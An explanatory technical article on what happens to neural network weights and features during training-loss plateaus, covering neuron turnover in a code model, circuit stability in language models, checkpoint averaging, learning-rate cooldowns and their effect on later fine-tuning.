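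Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's account of diffusion also predicts that the carriers of frequent constructs change more slowly. Wilam found no such relationship. Across the 19 early checkpoints, the median rank correlation between a construct's frequency and the share of its carriers that stayed was −0.07. A pilot study of 30 constructs had given +0.54, but the correlation disappeared with 162 constructs.

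Pashakhanloo and Koulakov expected the effect of frequency to carry over to nonlinear networks, so the result counts against that extension of their theory. It is weaker evidence against the theory itself, which describes a linear network that has finished learning. Wilam also had to estimate the frequencies from a public collection of 253,398 Python files, because the developers did not release OpenCoder's training data. Errors in the estimates would weaken any correlation. But the estimates were accurate enough to predict when a construct's response stopped shrinking, which happened about 1.2 times earlier for constructs ten times as common.

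There is little evidence for a second explanation, that new learning displaces old carriers. Carriers changed slightly more when other constructs' sets were growing, but the correlation was only 0.09. Neurons that belonged to many sets changed the least, which is the opposite of what competition for neurons would produce.

The third possibility is that neurons branch out to related constructs and respond less to their original one. An early analysis seemed to support this, but only because some words appeared in one set of prompts and not in the comparison set. In that analysis, neurons that left a set often began to respond to constructs that shared a word with their original one. The effect vanished when Wilam excluded the cases with mismatched words.

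The effect of weight decay is hard to assess because the developers did not publish its strength. At the usual default strength, it would account for only a small part of each step, and the weights grew during training instead of shrinking. Wilam does not rule out a minor contribution from it.

Wilam favours the remaining explanation, in which many sets of neurons can perform the same function and training moves among them. This fits the stable readout, the returning neurons and the fading influence of old carriers. It explains why the carriers can change without affecting behaviour, but not what moves them or why they slow down. It is therefore compatible with gradient noise driving the changes, and Wilam treats the two explanations as descriptions of one process at different levels. The proposed test is to train the same model twice on the same data, once with a constant learning rate and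 once with a falling one.

### Other language models

OpenCoder is one model from one training run, and the test prompts were synthetic. Studies of other language models also find late changes, but some parts of those models are much more stable than OpenCoder's carriers.

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how language models match a verb to its subject, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". They followed Pythia-1B, which has a billion weights, and ten versions of the smaller Pythia-410M, each with a different random start, through training. The larger model was right on 99.0% of test pairs after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, and on 94.8% at the end.

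How it found the answer changed in the meantime. Transformers use attention heads to move information between positions in a text. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 at first carried the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important. None of the 11 models had the same three most important heads at the end of training as at step 2,000.

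The most important neurons were more stable. Yao and colleagues looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons at the subject's position that controlled at least half of the model's preference for the right verb. In Pythia-1B, this group had 21 neurons at step 18,000, and 18 of them were still in it at the end. In the smaller models, a median of 85% of the group's neurons were in it at every checkpoint after step 8,000. So neurons can stay important while the heads they work with change.

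Wilam's sets contain thousands of neurons, and even the smallest have 744, whereas these groups contain only a few dozen. Wilam also chose neurons by how strongly they respond, while Yao and colleagues tested their effect on the model's answer. OpenCoder's changing sets could therefore contain a small, stable core.

The design of the model also seems to matter. In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons in two models by how much each one helped its model complete 906 simple facts and associations. OLMo-7B is a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token. OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 64 small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only eight of them.

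In the dense model, the overlap between the top 1% of feed-forward neurons at consecutive checkpoints peaked at 10.2% and then fell to 4.9%. In the mixture-of-experts model, it rose to 44.2%. Wang and colleagues divide the number of shared neurons by the number that appear in either set, so the dense model ended up keeping about 9% of its top neurons from one checkpoint to the next, and the mixture-of-experts model about 61%. The two models were trained on different data, which may explain part of the gap. It is unclear how much of the dense model's turnover is noise without repeated measurements like Wilam's.

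The mixture-of-experts model also kept changing. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compared the rankings of neurons inside its experts at different checkpoints. Rankings at neighbouring checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.94, but small changes added up, and the correlation between the first and last checkpoints was only 0.34. Neurons also changed rank when the share of tokens sent to each expert stayed almost the same, so shifts in those shares do not explain the change.

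Stability also depends on the size of the parts being compared. *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) studied how Pythia-1B represents the roles of words in a sentence, such as the instrument or the time of an action. The set of most important components stabilised by step 128 for instruments and locations and by step 5,000 for times, but only by step 50,000 for beneficiaries (the people an action is done for). The connections between components kept changing until the end of training.

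The components in that study are whole attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks. Pythia-1B has 144 of them, compared with the 147,456 neurons that Wilam tracked in OpenCoder. A block can keep its role while the neurons inside it change, and the two studies of OLMo-7B fit this pattern. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) found that the model's feed-forward blocks seemed to keep fairly stable roles in recalling facts, although some attention heads took on new roles late in training. Wang and colleagues found rapid turnover among the neurons in the same blocks.

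## How to tell optimisation from noise on a plateau

In each case below, one measure levelled out during training while the weights or features kept changing. The cases differ in what caused the change and whether it affected the network's answers.

| Case | What was flat | What moved | What drove it | Direction | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papyan and colleagues' image classifiers | Training accuracy | Features and readout | Falling cross-entropy, with help from weight decay | Towards neural collapse | Small rise in test accuracy in most networks |
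| Kunin and colleagues' ImageNet networks | Overall performance | Weights | Mostly gradient noise | None clearly identified | Unknown for individual images |
| Zhang and colleagues' ResNet101 | Average training loss | Weights, with a large full gradient | Gradient noise and steps too large to settle | Mostly back and forth | Unknown for individual images |
| Blanc and colleagues' label-noise experiments | Training error | Weights along the zero-loss set | Noise in the training targets | Towards flatter solutions | Better predictions on new inputs |
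| Grokking | Training accuracy, often with a loss near zero | Weights along the zero-loss set | Usually weight decay | Towards shorter weights | Large, late rise in held-out accuracy |
| Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's modular addition networks | Cross-entropy, within 10% | Features | Fixed-length steps and weight decay | Towards features of the sum | Held-out accuracy from 0% to over 90% |
| Wilam's code model | Loss where grammar restricts the next token | Neurons that respond to each construct | Unclear | Partly | Little at those positions |

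In the image classifiers, cross-entropy could keep falling after the training errors reached zero, so ordinary optimisation explains much of the movement. In grokking and the label-noise experiments, the weights already fitted the data, and another pressure moved them along the zero-loss set. Noise in a basin only scatters the weights around a centre, and extra steps bring no improvement. In the code model, the neurons that carried out a function changed, but the function stayed much the same.

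No single test can separate all the possible causes of change on a plateau, because several can act at once and movement in a consistent direction is not necessarily progress.

### Looking for a falling loss

The easiest test is to plot the loss on logarithmic axes, using the same examples at every checkpoint. The loss of a linear classifier on separable data eventually falls as 1/t, which is a straight downward line on these axes.

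Noise can hide this fall. If the loss is 0.026 + 1/t, it drops only from 0.027 to 0.02601 between steps 1,000 and 100,000, although the part that training can still reduce, 1/t, shrinks by a factor of 100. It is also possible to read too much into a falling cross-entropy, which may reflect only growing confidence in the same answers.

The gradient over all the training data, including the weight decay term, shows whether the weights are at a stationary point. For plain SGD with decay strength λ, this gradient is ∇L + λw. AdamW applies decay separately from the gradient, so the corresponding quantity is u + λw, where u is the optimiser's update before decay.

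A small gradient can still move the weights a long way. The two-weight model from the first section starts at (−5, 8) with a decay of 0.001. Once it fits its example, the gradient of the whole objective has a length of only about 0.009, but the weights still travel about 9 units before they stop. Averaging the gradient vectors over many steps before measuring their length helps distinguish steady movement from bouncing like that seen in the ResNet101.

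### Measuring movement over several gaps

Measuring the distance between checkpoints at several time gaps is more informative than measuring it at one. When the gap is ten times longer, the squared distance is about 100 times larger if the weights move steadily and about 10 times larger if they follow a random walk. It hardly changes if the weights have already explored their basin.

A second check uses three equally spaced checkpoints to measure the angle between successive movements of the weights, from the first checkpoint to the second and from the second to the third. The cosine of this angle is 1 for a straight path and about 0 for a random walk in many dimensions. For weights scattered around a fixed centre, it is about −0.5 if the gaps are long enough to make the positions independent, because a weight that has moved away from the centre tends to move back.

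Real results usually fall between these values because curvature differs between directions. Comparisons should use the same gap throughout training, as Wilam did for the code model's neurons.

A measure can also reach its maximum. For the earliest checkpoint in the code model, the change in carriers over 50,000 to 100,000 steps was already 97% of the maximum possible. Over a longer gap, the measure would barely have risen, even if the neurons were still changing rapidly.

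### Averaging the weights

If noise scatters the weights around a centre, the average of several checkpoints should lie closer to that centre than a typical checkpoint. In the one-weight example with a learning rate of 0.1, noise adds 0.026 to the average loss. Checkpoints saved at least 50 steps apart are nearly independent, so averaging ten of them reduces the added loss to about 0.0026.

*When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping, 2025) tested weight averaging on seven tasks, including translation, speech recognition and image classification. Averaged weights reached a target score in 78% of the usual number of steps, which saved an estimated 15% of computing time. The advantage nearly disappeared when the learning rate fell to zero, as expected if averaging and lowering the rate remove the same noise. Averaging without lowering the rate gave worse final results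 on every task except medical image reconstruction, where results varied widely between runs.

Language model developers have found larger gains during training at a constant learning rate. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), ByteDance's Seed team averaged checkpoints of several models and tested the averaged models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Averaging raised the score of a model with 13 billion weights from 31.1 to 36.6, and that of a model with 100 billion from 54.3 to 61.6.

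The team then continued the smaller model from 1.4 trillion training tokens for another 250 billion, once at a constant learning rate and once with a falling one. The averaged checkpoints from the constant-rate run did better than the falling-rate model at first and about as well later. This result favours averaging more than Ajroldi and colleagues' did, but it comes from one model.

Two later reports are consistent with the idea that averaging checkpoints and lowering the learning rate have much the same effect. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which describes a language model trained on 25 trillion tokens, the advantage of averaging shrank as the learning rate fell. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tried averaging checkpoints from the end of training, when the rate had already fallen, and found no decisive gain.

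If averaging checkpoints improves the model, the checkpoints were scattered, though not necessarily at random. Even gradient descent on the full dataset can bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss, and averaging removes that bouncing too. If the weights are still making steady progress, the average lags behind the latest checkpoint.

Averaging can also move the weights off a curved zero-loss set. In the model with output w₁w₂x, the weights (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both give an output of 1 when x is 1, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), gives 1.56. A worse result after averaging therefore doesn't rule out noise.

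### Lowering the learning rate

A cooldown lowers the learning rate towards zero over a short final stretch of training. In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 210 million weights for 26,400 steps, almost all at a constant learning rate, then lowered the rate over another 6,600. The loss on held-out text fell sharply during the cooldown, closely following the shape of the learning-rate curve.

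They repeated the cooldown from the same checkpoint with the training data in different orders, and averaged the weights of the resulting models. They also trained reference models for 59,400 steps and averaged those. This let them split the remaining loss into two parts:

bias = loss of the averaged weights − loss of the averaged reference weights

variance = average loss of the separate models − loss of the averaged weights

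For example, if the separate models had an average loss of 3.02, a model with their averaged weights had a loss of 2.99, and the reference had a loss of 2.97, the variance would be 0.03 and the bias 0.02. The variance is the loss added by scatter between runs, and the bias is an estimate of how far the loss could still fall with longer training.

Cooldowns that kept the learning rate high for longer had lower bias but higher variance. Schedules between the extremes did best, which suggests that large steps made useful progress as well as adding noise. In another experiment that supports this, Dremov and colleagues averaged four models cooled down on separate parts of the data. One longer run that used the same data and total computation did better than the average for every cooldown shape they tested.

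The gradients also changed as the learning rate fell. At first they tended to point against the optimiser's momentum, as they would if the weights were bouncing across a valley, but by the end they were slightly aligned with it. Plots of the loss showed a valley at the start of the cooldown, in line with Wen's river-valley account. But the model had been trained on only about 13 tokens per weight before the cooldown, so it was probably still some way from a true plateau.

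When loss drops during a cooldown, part of the drop comes from continued training and part from removing noise. Linear readouts fitted to the model's layers improved during the cooldown, most in the last layers. A fair comparison needs a second branch that trains on the same data for the same number of steps at the pre-cooldown learning rate. OpenCoder's annealing branch had no such control.

Two cooldowns can show whether progress was hidden on the plateau. Suppose the loss stays within 0.05 of 2.50 from step 50,000 to step 100,000, and we run identical cooldowns from each end of that stretch. If the earlier one finishes at 2.40 and the later one at 2.37, the 50,000 steps between them reduced the loss. If both finish at 2.40, those steps did not measurably reduce it. The network can still move along the zero-loss set without changing the loss, so we also need to compare what the two networks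 compute.

### Comparing predictions and features

Comparing two networks' answers to the same held-out inputs reveals changes that don't show up in accuracy. Noise also flips some answers near the decision boundary, so the comparison needs a baseline, such as the disagreement between two cooldowns run from one checkpoint with different batch orders. Even if two networks agree on every input tested, they may differ on others.

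Refitting the readout tests whether the features support better answers than the network gives, as in the modular addition experiments. It can miss changes in which neurons carry the information, because the new readout adapts to them. Applying an old readout to the new features can detect those changes. If the old readout fails but readouts fitted at each time work equally well, the information is still present but arranged differently. A uniform change in the scale of the features can also make the old readout's answers wrong, so the test is worth repeating on standardised features.

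For classifiers, if NC1 keeps falling when measured on the same images and by the same definition, the features are still gathering around their class means. A flat NC1 is weaker evidence that the features have settled, because they may still be rotating.

The local learning coefficient measures how much room there is to change the weights without raising the loss much. Consider all the weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

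volume ∝ ε^a,

and the exponent a is the local learning coefficient. For one weight with loss x², the region has a width proportional to √ε, so the coefficient is 0.5. It is 1 for two weights with loss x² + y², but only 0.25 for one weight with loss x⁴, which is much flatter near its minimum. A lower coefficient means that more of the nearby weight settings are almost as good.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks the local learning coefficient while transformers train on two kinds of task, and presents preliminary evidence that it changes along with the models' structure and behaviour. A change in the coefficient during a plateau would suggest that the weights had reached a different kind of region in the loss landscape.

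The coefficient can stay constant while a model's behaviour changes. In the two-weight model, it stays at 0.5 as the weights move along the zero-loss line, although the model's output on new inputs changes. In a large network, researchers have to estimate the coefficient by sampling nearby weights, and the result can depend on how they sample. The definition also assumes that the weights are at a minimum, which is doubtful for many networks on a plateau.

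### Diagnosing one run

Suppose an image classifier, trained with weight decay, labels every training image correctly. Between steps 100,000 and 150,000, its cross-entropy stays within 5% of 0.010, but its weight vector moves by a tenth of its length. The table gives the results that would favour optimisation and those that would favour noise as the explanation.

| Test | Loss still falling | Weight decay on the zero-loss set | Noise in a basin | Changing neurons, same function |
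|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss after identical cooldowns from both steps | Lower from the later step | About equal | About equal | About equal |
| Growth in squared distance over a tenfold longer gap | Up to a hundredfold | Up to a hundredfold | Little, once the gap is long | Often about tenfold |
| Length of the weights | Often rises | Falls | Steady | Steady |
| Held-out answers after the cooldowns | May change | May change | Same, apart from noise | Same, apart from noise |
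| Old readout on the new features | May fail | May fail | Works | Fails, but a refit works |

In a hypothetical run, both cooldowns end with a training loss of 0.008. The norm of the weights has fallen by 6%, and the squared distance between the weights at two points in training grows seventyfold when the gap between those points increases from 1,000 to 10,000 steps. The two cooled networks disagree on 4% of held-out images, compared with 1% for two cooldowns from the same checkpoint.

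These results point to weight decay. The distance grows too fast for a random walk, and the change in answers is too large for the measured noise to explain. The equal training losses are also evidence against ordinary optimisation as the main cause.

A stronger test would be to restart training from step 100,000 without weight decay. If the steady movement stops and the disagreement drops to about 1%, weight decay probably caused both. The cross-entropy may also fall further without decay as the weights grow, so another branch should hold the length of the weights fixed. Even after these tests, deciding which network is better requires comparing their accuracy on the held-out images.

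### Choosing when to stop

The length of a plateau is a poor guide to when to stop training. Further training produced most of the useful learning in some grokking runs, but it brings no lasting gain when the network is only fluctuating around a settled state. It can also lower held-out accuracy after a long rise, as in anti-grokking.

Weight decay acts over a time scale of about 1/(ηλ) steps in optimisers such as AdamW, which gives a rough guide to how long to observe a plateau. With a learning rate η of 0.0003 and a decay λ of 0.1, this is about 33,000 steps, so 5,000 steps would be too few to show much of the eventual effect of decay.

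When to stop training also depends on whether the network will later be fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a narrower task. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that OLMo-1B kept improving as its training on general text grew from 2.3 trillion to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on an instruction-following test and about 2% lower on several general benchmarks. The researchers did not see this harm in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

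"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" attributes the difficulty to growing sensitivity, meaning that the same change to the weights damages a model more after longer training. To test this, the researchers trained models with 15 million to 90 million weights on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the finished weights. The damage increased with the amount of training and, with enough noise, eventually outweighed the benefit of the extra training.

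The original models were still improving, so none of this shows that training on a plateau is harmful. Springer and colleagues also cite earlier work by Liu and colleagues in which training beyond convergence made models better at later tasks.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of the harm to the falling learning rate. A lower rate lets training enter sharper regions, where a fine-tuning step of a given size changes the model more. In two models trained mostly at a constant rate, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, estimated sharpness stayed level until the rate fell, then rose steeply. From that point on, SmolLM3 also lost more of its general abilities when fine-tuned.

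Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Springer and colleagues' small models all finished at a learning rate of zero, so a difference in the final rate can't explain their results. But the longer runs spent more steps at low rates, so both explanations may be partly right.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the learning rate schedule more directly in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights under several schedules, and tuned the fine-tuning learning rate separately for each. The table compares a constant learning rate with the best schedule that lowered it.

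| Model | Difference in loss before fine-tuning | Difference in average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | +0.071 | +0.3 points |
| 8 billion weights | +0.127 | +1.1 points |
| 1 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | +0.7 points |

The constant-rate models were worse before fine-tuning but better after it. The gains were small, but they appeared in all three comparisons. Lowering the learning rate had also made the 1-billion-weight model two to three times as sharp.

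A cooldown is therefore useful for measuring how much of a plateau's loss comes from noise, but the cooled weights may not be the best ones to fine-tune. Developers can also save the weights from before the cooldown and fine-tune both versions to see which works better. A lower learning rate during fine-tuning can also help. In four models with about a billion weights each, Rofin and colleagues found that lower rates preserved more of the original abilities at the same fine-tuning loss.
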